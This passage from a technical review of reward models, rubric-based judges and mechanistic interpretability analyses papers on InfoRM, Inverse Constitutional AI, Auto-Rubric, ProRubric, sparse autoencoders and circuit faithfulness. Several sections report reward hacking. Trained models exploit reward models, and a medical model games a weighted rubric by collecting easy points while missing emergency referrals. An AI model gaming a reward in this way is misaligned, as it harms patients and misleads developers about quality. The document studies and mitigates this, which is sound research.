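Here H is the entropy of the labels, which training can't change. If q is the Bradley–Terry formula, raising this bound is the same as lowering the ordinary preference loss. For the other quantity, any fixed distribution r gives an upper bound:

I(Z; response) ≤ E[KL(p(Z | response) ‖ r(Z))]

The developer can therefore minimise the preference loss plus β times the KL divergence. If r is a standard normal distribution, a number in Z that has distribution r for every response adds nothing to the divergence. If its mean shifts by one standard deviation for some response, it adds 0.72 bits for that response. The variational code for weights uses the same kind of penalty, but applies it to the weights rather than to what the network records about each response.

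This makes the bottleneck different from a penalty on description length, as the earlier example of two rules for preference pairs shows. "The longer answer wins" supplies 0.12 bits of information about each label, and the richer rule supplies 0.39. Suppose, as a simplification, that Z holds only a one-bit verdict on which response wins. Both verdicts then receive the same penalty, so the bottleneck favours the richer rule however few pairs there are, even though that rule takes 190 more bits to state. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.20 bits, so only the richer verdict scores better than a Z that holds no information.

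However, the bottleneck filters information by its relevance to the labels, which can differ from its relevance to what people want. If judges favour the longer of two equally good answers, length helps predict their labels and can pass through. A tighter bottleneck may remove length, but it could also remove a rarely relevant feature that people care about, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous interaction.

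With GPT-4 as the judge, language models trained with InfoRM improved more over their starting point than those trained with a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues also found, across four language models and 15 datasets, that answers that exploited the reward model lay far from ordinary answers in the space of Z. Penalising this distance during reinforcement learning improved results further. To detect over-optimisation, they report the share of answers so far out that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers should lie there. However, an unusual but excellent answer could also lie far out. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative answers and judged the final results, so any bias it has could affect both.

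A reward model with a bottleneck can still benefit from being larger. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a bottleneck with separate parts to an otherwise unchanged language model. Training took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2 in the main mathematics experiments, and accuracy on the harder benchmarks kept improving as the model grew to 72 billion parameters.

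Hidden-state regularisation, which Yang, Ding and colleagues proposed in 2024, works in nearly the opposite way. It tries to preserve what the language model already knows while the network learns to score responses. The reward model keeps the layer that generates text, and training minimises

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

Both losses depend on the same internal states, so the preference data can't freely overwrite them. *On the Robustness of Reward Models* (2025) proposes a simpler penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. The penalty can remove a constant shift in all the scores without making any prediction worse. It doesn't directly limit the gap between two responses' scores, because scores of 100 and −100 also add up to zero.

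Hidden-state regularisation doesn't guarantee robustness. *HARVE* tested a 3-billion-parameter model from the GRM family, which uses this regularisation, and the model scored the genuine response higher in only 21% of pairs in the "hedge stripping" category. *HARVE* didn't test an unregularised copy of the same model, so the result doesn't show whether the regularisation helped.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

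Even a reward model with perfect information about the responses may be unable to match the labels, because judges' combined preferences can form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. This can happen even if every judge is consistent, for example if a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B.

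The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a win rate of 2/3 when the score difference is ln 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. These differences add up to 2.08, but score differences around any loop must add up to zero. If all the comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% every time. Its average log loss is 1 bit per comparison, which is 0.082 bits more than the 0.918 bits from predicting the true win rates.

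Now suppose the reward model uses a coarser representation that can't distinguish A from C. It has to give them the same score, so it can't express the preference for C over A, and the cycle disappears from the data as the model represents it. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so A and C, treated as one response, beat B half the time. Equal scores for all three responses fit that perfectly.

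Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss always splits into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from merging responses that judges treat differently. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the win rates visible through the representation and those the scores predict. In the example, the coarse representation has an embedding loss of 0.082 bits and no agreement cost, while the fine one has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.082 bits. More generally, refining a representation never increases the squared error caused by merging, and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises as more cycles become visible.

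In tests on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

Cycles alone can't explain why the largest representation would do worse. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, a reward model using it can reproduce the coarser model's scores by giving equal scores to the responses that the coarser representation merges. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest possible total therefore can't rise as the representation becomes finer, and in the example it stayed at 0.082 bits. If an intermediate size is best, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or a restriction on the allowed scores. The lower bound that Dong and colleagues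 prove includes a restriction on the allowed scores.

A finer representation can still cause problems when a developer optimises against the score. Suppose the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A and B as of either other pair. The best fit then puts A 0.27 points above B, with C halfway between them. A language model trained on these scores will move towards A because of which pairs the developer chose to collect, even though two-thirds of judges prefer C to A. The coarse representation would score A and C equally, and put both above or below B depending on which comparisons were more common.

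Merging responses hides this disagreement without resolving it. A reward model that inferred each judge's group from the prompt could fit all three rankings, but it would rely on a feature that, much like the recruitment wave in COMMUNITY, may not carry over to new judges.

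## Can a short list of written criteria replace a reward model?

If a reward model favours long answers, a developer can't simply delete that preference from the network, whereas a written rule such as "choose the more concise answer" is easy to read and edit. Several research groups therefore try to turn preference pairs into a short list of criteria, which a language model, here called the judge model, applies to new responses. Researchers usually call this list a rubric, or a constitution if it is meant to explain a whole dataset.

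Earlier readable reward models relied on features that someone had to choose in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that rates responses on 13 named features and combines the ratings with weights fitted to data. Others used decision trees, which reach a score through a series of questions about the response. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a new dimension to such a model can mean retraining it. The R3 judge model accepts any written rubric as part of its input, so changing the criteria only requires changing the text, but someone still has to find criteria that match people's preferences.

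### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. Findeis and colleagues reverse the process. They start with the judgements and look for at most n principles that maximise

agreement(original labels, labels from the judge model given the principles)

This resembles a two-part code. The limit n stands in for the length of the hypothesis, and the disagreements stand in for the cost of the data. Their algorithm has five steps:

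1. A language model reads a preference pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings, since different pairs often lead to nearly the same principle.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, voting for one of the two responses or marking the principle as not relevant.
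5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to recover the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

Testing and filtering matter most. Without them, performance fell on every dataset in the ablation experiments.

The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already agrees with most of these labels, so a constitution can't improve its accuracy much. Findeis and colleagues therefore also flipped every label, to see whether the method could recover preferences opposite to GPT-4o's. With principles learnt from 65 flipped pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the flipped labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

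This shows that a few sentences can override a model's default preferences, but not that the method found the best short description of the labels. If a judge model agrees with 27% of flipped labels, reversing its verdicts would raise agreement to 73%, and "choose the response you like less" is shorter than any constitution. Findeis and colleagues include a reversed judge among their baselines and note that it can't adapt to datasets with other preferences.

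The constitution doesn't strictly compress this dataset either, because it takes more bits to store than it saves. A predictor that is right 66% of the time saves about 0.075 bits per label, or 49 bits over 648 labels, which is enough to store about six characters of plain text. With tens of thousands of labels, a list with the same accuracy could save more bits than it takes to store.

The method may be more useful for finding biases. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Preferring the "overly lengthy" response matched 57% of the relevant labels in Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced dataset, and 58% in PRISM, and applied to about 97% of pairs in both. Preferring numbered lists matched 72% of the relevant labels in PRISM but applied to only 18% of pairs. Preferring neutrality over information matched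 58% in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena, so judges in the two datasets seem to differ on this.

A principle that matches judges' choices doesn't show that they followed it. Judges who pick longer answers, for example, may do so because those answers contain more information. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. But a developer who doesn't want a model to prefer padding can delete the principle favoring longer answers, whatever the judges' reasons were.

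### Auto-Rubric

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method called Auto-Rubric. For each preference pair, a language model writes criteria that should explain the label. The method then checks whether a judge model using those criteria picks the preferred response. If it doesn't, the language model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by people, the judge matched 86% of the labels using the first drafts and 96% using the revised criteria.

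High accuracy at this stage is weak evidence, because a language model that is told which response won can usually produce a criterion that favours it, even if the label was a mistake. The next stage has to reduce a large pool of these criteria to a set that works on new pairs.

To do this, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then look for a set R that maximises the coding rate

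C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

where E is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is the error allowed when encoding the embeddings. The determinant, written det, grows with the volume that the embeddings span. Criteria that point in different directions therefore score higher than criteria that repeat each other.

For example, suppose every embedding has length 1 and ε is 0.5, the value Xie and colleagues use. One criterion then has a coding rate of 1.16 bits. Adding a second criterion at right angles to it raises the rate to 1.58 bits, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 1.16. If the set already contains two criteria at right angles, adding a copy of either one lowers the rate from 1.58 to 1.55, because dividing by |R| shrinks every criterion's contribution.

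The algorithm processes ten preference pairs at a time and repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most. It stops when the gain is below 0.002 for two consecutive batches. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, and a final step grouped them under five headings, including factual accuracy and clear presentation.

Xie and colleagues call this stage compression, but the coding rate measures how varied the criteria are and doesn't use the preference labels. An unusual criterion that explains one mistaken label can raise the coding rate more than a useful criterion that resembles one already in the set. Selecting by coding rate still worked better than selecting at random, with 82.3% accuracy on RewardBench2 compared with 79.1%.

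The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge model, and of two trained reward models of similar size. The last column is the average over four benchmarks.

| System | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without criteria | 74.4 | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric | 80.9 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
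| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 78.2 | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 86.5 | 96.0 | 90.9 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that a judge model using criteria from 70 pairs outscored the Qwen-based Skywork reward model, which was trained on 26 million. But the judge did about as well as that reward model without any criteria, and the criteria raised its average by less than three points. The judge also reasoned before each verdict and voted up to ten times per comparison, which takes more compute than a single pass through a reward model. Even with the criteria, it scored six points below the Llama-based reward model. Inverse Constitutional AI came within 0.2 points of Auto-Rubric with this judge, but was 2.7 points behind with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

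The written criteria may have a clearer advantage in training. Xie and colleagues trained a language model on preference labels from their judge model and tested it on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult prompts. The trained model won 54.2% of comparisons, slightly fewer than a model trained with a Skywork reward model. After a correction for length and style, it won 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for the Skywork-trained model.

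### A bonus for short rubrics

Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric produce one list for a whole dataset. *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write a new rubric for each prompt. It alternates between training this generator and training a judge model that scores each response separately. The judge scores each criterion as the probability it gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false", which produces fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts.

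When training the generator, Jiang and colleagues sample six rubrics for each preference pair. A rubric succeeds if the judge model, using it, gives the preferred response the higher score. The generator's reward for each rubric is

- −1 if the rubric fails
- 1 if it succeeds
- 1.1 if it succeeds, has the fewest items of all the successful rubrics, and the successful rubrics average at least five items.

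Each part of the rule prevents a different problem. The penalty for failure stops the generator from writing short rubrics that choose the wrong response. The bonus discourages padding with repeated or trivial criteria. The five-item condition removes the incentive to shorten rubrics that are already brief, since further cuts might drop criteria that matter for other responses.

Suppose four of the six rubrics succeed, with 4, 6, 7 and 8 items. Their average is 6.25, so the four-item rubric earns 1.1 and the other three earn 1. If they had 3, 4, 5 and 6 items instead, the average would be 4.5 and all four would earn 1. Because the condition applies only to the average, a one-item rubric would earn the bonus if the other three had 7 items each. The rule counts items, not words, so the generator could shorten a rubric by combining several demands into one item.

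The bonus is small compared with the two-point difference between success and failure, but it can have a disproportionate effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales the rewards within each group of samples. If all six rubrics succeed, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so training on that pair depends entirely on length.

Removing the bonus lowered the average score across ten reward-model tests from 73.1 to 72.3, but it raised scores on two of the instruction-following tests by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for preferring shorter rubrics.

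### How much the judge model contributes

A rubric can be short partly because the judge model already encodes what the words mean. In a programming task, the Auto-Rubric heading about strict compliance with requirements led the judge model to detect that a function returned the wrong type of value, although no criterion mentioned functions or types. Someone without a language model would need the judge model's billions of weights as well as the rubric to have the full scoring rule. A short explanation of a network can similarly hide the complexity of translating between the network and the explanation's terms.

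The results depend heavily on the judge model. On RewardBench2, the same Auto-Rubric criteria raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 80.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Findeis and colleagues also found that, on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the constitutions that GPT-4o used successfully.

This also limits how much a developer can control the scores by editing the list, because an edit only works if the judge model follows it. Xie and colleagues accept this dependence on the judge model and say their method multiplies the model's ability rather than replacing it. Jiang and colleagues train the judge model to apply rubrics more reliably, but this moves some of the learned preferences back into weights that nobody can read.

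### Applying and combining principles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that a constitution isn't a complete decision rule. If one principle favours the shorter response and another favours the more detailed one, the list doesn't determine which response should win. The paper separates three tasks that may involve different models: proposing the principles, applying each one to a pair of responses, and combining the votes into a verdict.

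They tested this on three datasets with six combinations of models. Two common measures of a principle are its coverage, the share of pairs it applies to, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs on which it favours the preferred response. Both depend on the judge applying the principle. For principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it applied, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favoured. A single model judging the same cases twice gave the same answer 81% of the time, so random variation accounts for much of the disagreement but not all.

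The verdicts also depend on how the principles' votes are combined. A language model that read the whole constitution recovered 64.5% of the test labels, while a majority vote of the principles recovered 60.7%. The two methods gave the same verdict on only 73% of pairs. The language model's advantage may come from criteria or priorities that aren't in the constitution. If so, the constitution doesn't explain that part of the model's accuracy.

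Decision trees would show how the principles are combined, but they recovered only 58.0% of the labels. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of d principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, whereas a rule that follows the first applicable principle in a fixed order needs only 59. A tree small enough to read therefore can't reproduce a vote among many weak reasons, even though the instruction "count the votes" is very short.

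Their partial remedy, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they succeeded and failed. With the improved principles, majority vote recovered 64.6% of the labels and the language model 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78% of pairs. A developer could then use majority vote, the transparent method, and lose little accuracy. However, different models still agreed only 73% of the time on which response a principle favoured. The rewritten principles had better coverage and accuracy than the originals, but the language model's overall accuracy rose by just one point. Improving principles one at a time doesn't ensure a much better list, because several good principles may be right about the same pairs.

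### Rewards for the easiest criteria

How verdicts are combined matters even more when a developer trains a language model against a rubric. Most systems use a weighted sum, in which each satisfied criterion adds a fixed number of points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this method for medical advice. Reminding a patient to drink water can earn as many points as correctly deciding that they need emergency care, and it is much easier. A language model can therefore fail to recognize an emergency and make up the lost points with easy advice.

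In the experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on medical rubrics of this kind and over-optimised them, even though every criterion in the reward was readable. Its score on similar rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

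A language model scored the answers on both sets of criteria, so its own biases could affect the results. However, two judge models from different families, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the decline, since shortening the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged.

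The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. Suppose a group contains the emergency decision, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two easy criteria, each of which it meets 90% of the time. If the three are independent and equally weighted, a ten-percentage-point improvement on any of them raises a weighted sum by an average of about 0.033 of the group's points. Under ProRubric, the same improvement adds an average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the emergency decision and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 for an easy criterion.

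Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds all of the group's points if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The clause covers mistakes that no criterion in the original rubric forbade.

ProRubric raised the score on the training-style rubrics from 32.1 to 35.0, and the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up points from different groups, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Similarly, Rubric-ARROW gives strict rules three times the weight of general principles, but three satisfied principles can still make up for one broken rule.

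A developer can look for such incentives before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the reward barely distinguished losing that advice from a change in wording.

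## Does counting features or circuit parts measure how simple an explanation is?

The number of items in a rubric is a rough measure of its length, because one item can combine several demands. Mechanistic explanations have a similar problem. Researchers usually measure their size by counting either the features active on an input or the parts of the network involved in a behaviour. A low count can mean that the explanation is simple, or that its complexity lies in something the count leaves out.

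### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. GPT-2 Small, which interpretability researchers often study, has 768 activations per token at each layer. A single activation rarely corresponds to a concept people would recognise. One hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has activations, so each concept is spread over many activations and each activation helps represent many concepts.

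A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations approximately from a learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dictionary entry is a feature, and z gives its strength on the current token. In a reward model, for example, 768 activations might become 0.8 of an "apology" feature plus 0.3 of a "numbered list" feature, with thousands of other features at zero.

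L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z, usually averaged over many tokens. L0 isn't differentiable, so it can't easily be minimised in training, and developers typically penalise the L1 norm instead. They then plot each autoencoder's L0 against its reconstruction error, which is how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. An autoencoder that is lower on both axes counts as better. The plot has no axis for dictionary size.

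### Wider dictionaries and narrower features

A larger dictionary can contain more specific entries, so the autoencoder needs fewer of them for each token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every set of activations in the dataset. L0 is then 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but the "explanation" of each token only identifies which data point it is.

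Less extreme dictionaries show feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a broader one. This is useful when the narrow features mark a real distinction, but Ayonrinde and colleagues cite earlier work in which an autoencoder learned dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Suppose 10% of passages are in French, 10% are questions, and the two properties are independent. An autoencoder with one feature for each property has an average of 0.2 active features per passage (its L0). Another autoencoder could have three features, for French questions, other French passages and other questions. It can rebuild the same activations with an L0 of 0.19, because a French question activates one feature instead of two. Splitting features this way lowers L0 if the two properties ever occur together, even if the combination has no significance of its own.

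### Description length instead of L0

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose comparing autoencoders by description length. A sender transmits the active features for each token, and a receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The cost per token is roughly at most

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each feature's strength and D is the number of dictionary entries. The sender needs log₂ D bits to say which entry is active, so every active feature costs more in a wider dictionary.

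A more exact calculation of description length uses how often each feature is active. For features that are either on or off, the two-feature code for French and questions takes 0.938 bits per passage, and the three-feature code takes 0.954. The two original features therefore give a shorter description, although splitting them gives a lower L0. If four-fifths of the French passages were questions, the three-feature code would take 0.685 bits, and splitting would shorten the description.

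A short code can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity. A person must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several active features must be the sum of their individual explanations. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. The standard decoder meets the requirement because it adds entries together. A non-linear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one feature could then depend on all the others.

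The requirement also permits decoders in which one feature can be active only if another is. Suppose half the photographs in a set show animals, and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary autoencoder might learn "bird" and "other animal", which together take 1.62 bits per photograph. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 1.5 bits. But the first code has the lower L0, averaging 0.5 active features per photograph compared with 0.75 for the second.

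To test the approach, the researchers trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits. They compared settings with the same reconstruction error on test images and rounded each non-zero strength to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, while very wide ones contained features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

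This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the images were simple and the researchers judged the features by looking at them instead of testing whether people understood them better. The method also requires training many autoencoders and choosing among them, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated description lengths for GPT-2 using an existing autoencoder. With 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, it takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but their formula gives about 2,006, because the 7 bits for an entry's strength should be added to the 1,999 bits that identify the entry, not multiplied by them. The autoencoder still has the shorter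 code, but it loses some information that the larger dictionary keeps, so the remaining gap doesn't show much.

### The cost of the dictionary

*Interpretability as Compression* includes the decoder in its definition of description length but leaves it out of the calculations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so the bits it adds per token become negligible as the dataset grows. Leaving it out is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data.

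For example, suppose each active feature's value takes 8 bits. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so an autoencoder with 50 active features per token takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits per token. One with 40 active features from a dictionary of 65,536 takes 40 × (16 + 8) = 960 bits, so the wider dictionary looks simpler. If the dictionary has one entry for each token in a dataset of 1,048,576 tokens, each token needs only one active feature, which takes 20 + 8 = 28 bits.

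Each dictionary entry contains 768 numbers and so takes 6,144 bits to send. The table divides the bits for the whole dictionary among the tokens in this dataset.

| Dictionary | Active features, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 entries | 1,100 | 96 | 1,196 |
| 65,536 entries | 960 | 384 | 1,344 |
| One entry per token | 28 | 6,144 | 6,172 |

Once the dictionary is included, the code with one entry per token is longer than sending the activations directly, which takes 6,144 bits. The order of the other two codes also reverses. The wider dictionary saves 140 bits per token but takes about 302 million more bits to send, so its total is shorter only after about 2.2 million tokens.

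The digit experiment guarded against memorisation differently, by requiring the same error on test images. A dictionary that only stores the training images will usually reconstruct new ones poorly.

A code that is short even with its dictionary included might not identify the units that the network uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tested this on multiple-choice science questions. Its hypothesis was that a language model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. If certain features hold the position, replacing their values with those from another question should change the model's answer predictably.

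Averaged over layers, the predictions were right 54% of the time for Gemma-2 2B and 55% for Llama-3.1 8B when the researchers chose among sparse autoencoder features, and 63% and 69% when they chose among the original activations. They used publicly available autoencoders, so better ones might do better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that sparse features are the natural units of an explanation.

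### Minimal and complete circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computes them. Researchers try to describe the computation with transcoders, which apply a sparse dictionary to what a layer computes, or by splitting up the weights. They also look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that each carry out one behaviour.

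Much of this research uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small does this and set out criteria for a good circuit. A circuit C is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full network M when everything outside it is ablated. It should also meet two further criteria, where F is performance on the task and "∖ K" means with the parts in K removed:

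- Completeness: for every set K of parts in the circuit, F(C ∖ K) is close to F(M ∖ K).
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is a set K of other parts in the circuit such that removing v as well as K changes F(C ∖ K) noticeably.

Suppose a reward model has two units that count words, and either one is enough to raise the scores of long answers. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because ablating that unit removes the circuit's preference for length but not the full network's. If the circuit contains both units, removing either one alone has no effect, so a test that removes one unit at a time would suggest that each is unnecessary. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, both belong in the circuit because each matters once the other is gone. The smallest faithful circuit can therefore omit a backup mechanism, and a developer who relied on that circuit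 would wrongly expect ablating its one unit to remove the model's length bias.

### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

As Mueller and colleagues note, earlier tests of minimality required someone to analyse the circuit by hand. Their benchmark instead measures how faithfulness changes with circuit size. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over an alternative, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. If the full network has m = 3, the ablated network has −1 and the circuit has 2, then f is 3/4.

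Each method has to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. The other is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so its best value is 0. If a network contains parts that work against the correct answer, a circuit without them can have f above 1, which improves the first score but worsens the second. The second score is more relevant to explaining what the network does, as opposed to how it succeeds.

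Using a whole curve prevents researchers from picking a convenient size, but differences between very small circuits barely affect the areas. Suppose one method's circuits are perfectly faithful from 1% of connections upwards and another's only from 5%, with f = 0 at the next smaller size tested in each case. The other method needs circuits five times as large, but their second scores are about 0.008 and 0.035, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The difference between 1% and 5% might matter a great deal to someone who has to read the circuit.

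Four teams entered a later competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective ways to find circuits included combining several methods and filtering out parts whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable.

### How the choice of ablation changes the circuit

Researchers usually ablate the parts outside a circuit by replacing their activations with either their average values (mean ablation) or their values on a related input, such as the same sentence with different names (counterfactual ablation).

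Mueller and colleagues compared counterfactual and mean ablation, using a linear approximation to estimate the effect of each connection. On the names task in GPT-2, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual ablation and 0.29 for those found with mean ablation. However, they tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the results directly. In that network, the method ranked a true connection above a false one 78% of the time with mean ablation and 73% with counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation's large advantage on GPT-2 may therefore come partly from its use in the test.

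*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined three published circuits, including Wang and colleagues', and found that small, reasonable changes to the testing procedure often altered the faithfulness score significantly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changed the inputs instead, and found that a circuit discovered on one version of the names task could get very different scores on other versions, such as sentences with three people instead of two.

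Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explain how counterfactual ablation can understate the size of a circuit. In one of their tasks, a model has to continue a line of Python code differently depending on whether a variable was created as a set or as text. The two inputs in each pair use the same variable name, so counterfactual ablation leaves the name in place, and a circuit can score well without the parts that copy it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, the researchers got good scores much more easily with counterfactual ablation but found the circuits less satisfying.

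### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to have small circuits, rather than looking for them in ordinary networks. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when everything outside it was mean-ablated. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar overall loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the circuit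 was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

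A circuit for closing lists has 7 nodes and 4 connections in its simplified form. It counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake in tests, as did similarly capable dense models. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small number of connections.

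These counts also exclude the connections that a task doesn't use. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The list circuit's components have 283, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The list circuit's small size therefore depends on knowing the task in advance, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without that knowledge. Each circuit they interpreted took about a day of a researcher's time, partly to remove unnecessary nodes.

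With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. But each non-zero weight then takes more bits to locate, as with a wider dictionary. Ten times as many possible positions add about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight, and counting connections leaves these bits out.

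The researchers also tried reducing each node in a circuit to two values, on and off. If this works, an explanation only has to account for when a node is active, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but models with more non-zero weights were generally less affected by this change, although their circuits were larger. The two measures of simplicity can therefore rank models differently.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that some nodes still serve several unrelated purposes in the more complex tasks. The circuits don't fully pass a stricter test than mean ablation, in which each supposedly irrelevant node is replaced with any value it normally takes. Scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult, and complex behaviour in capable models may have no simple description.

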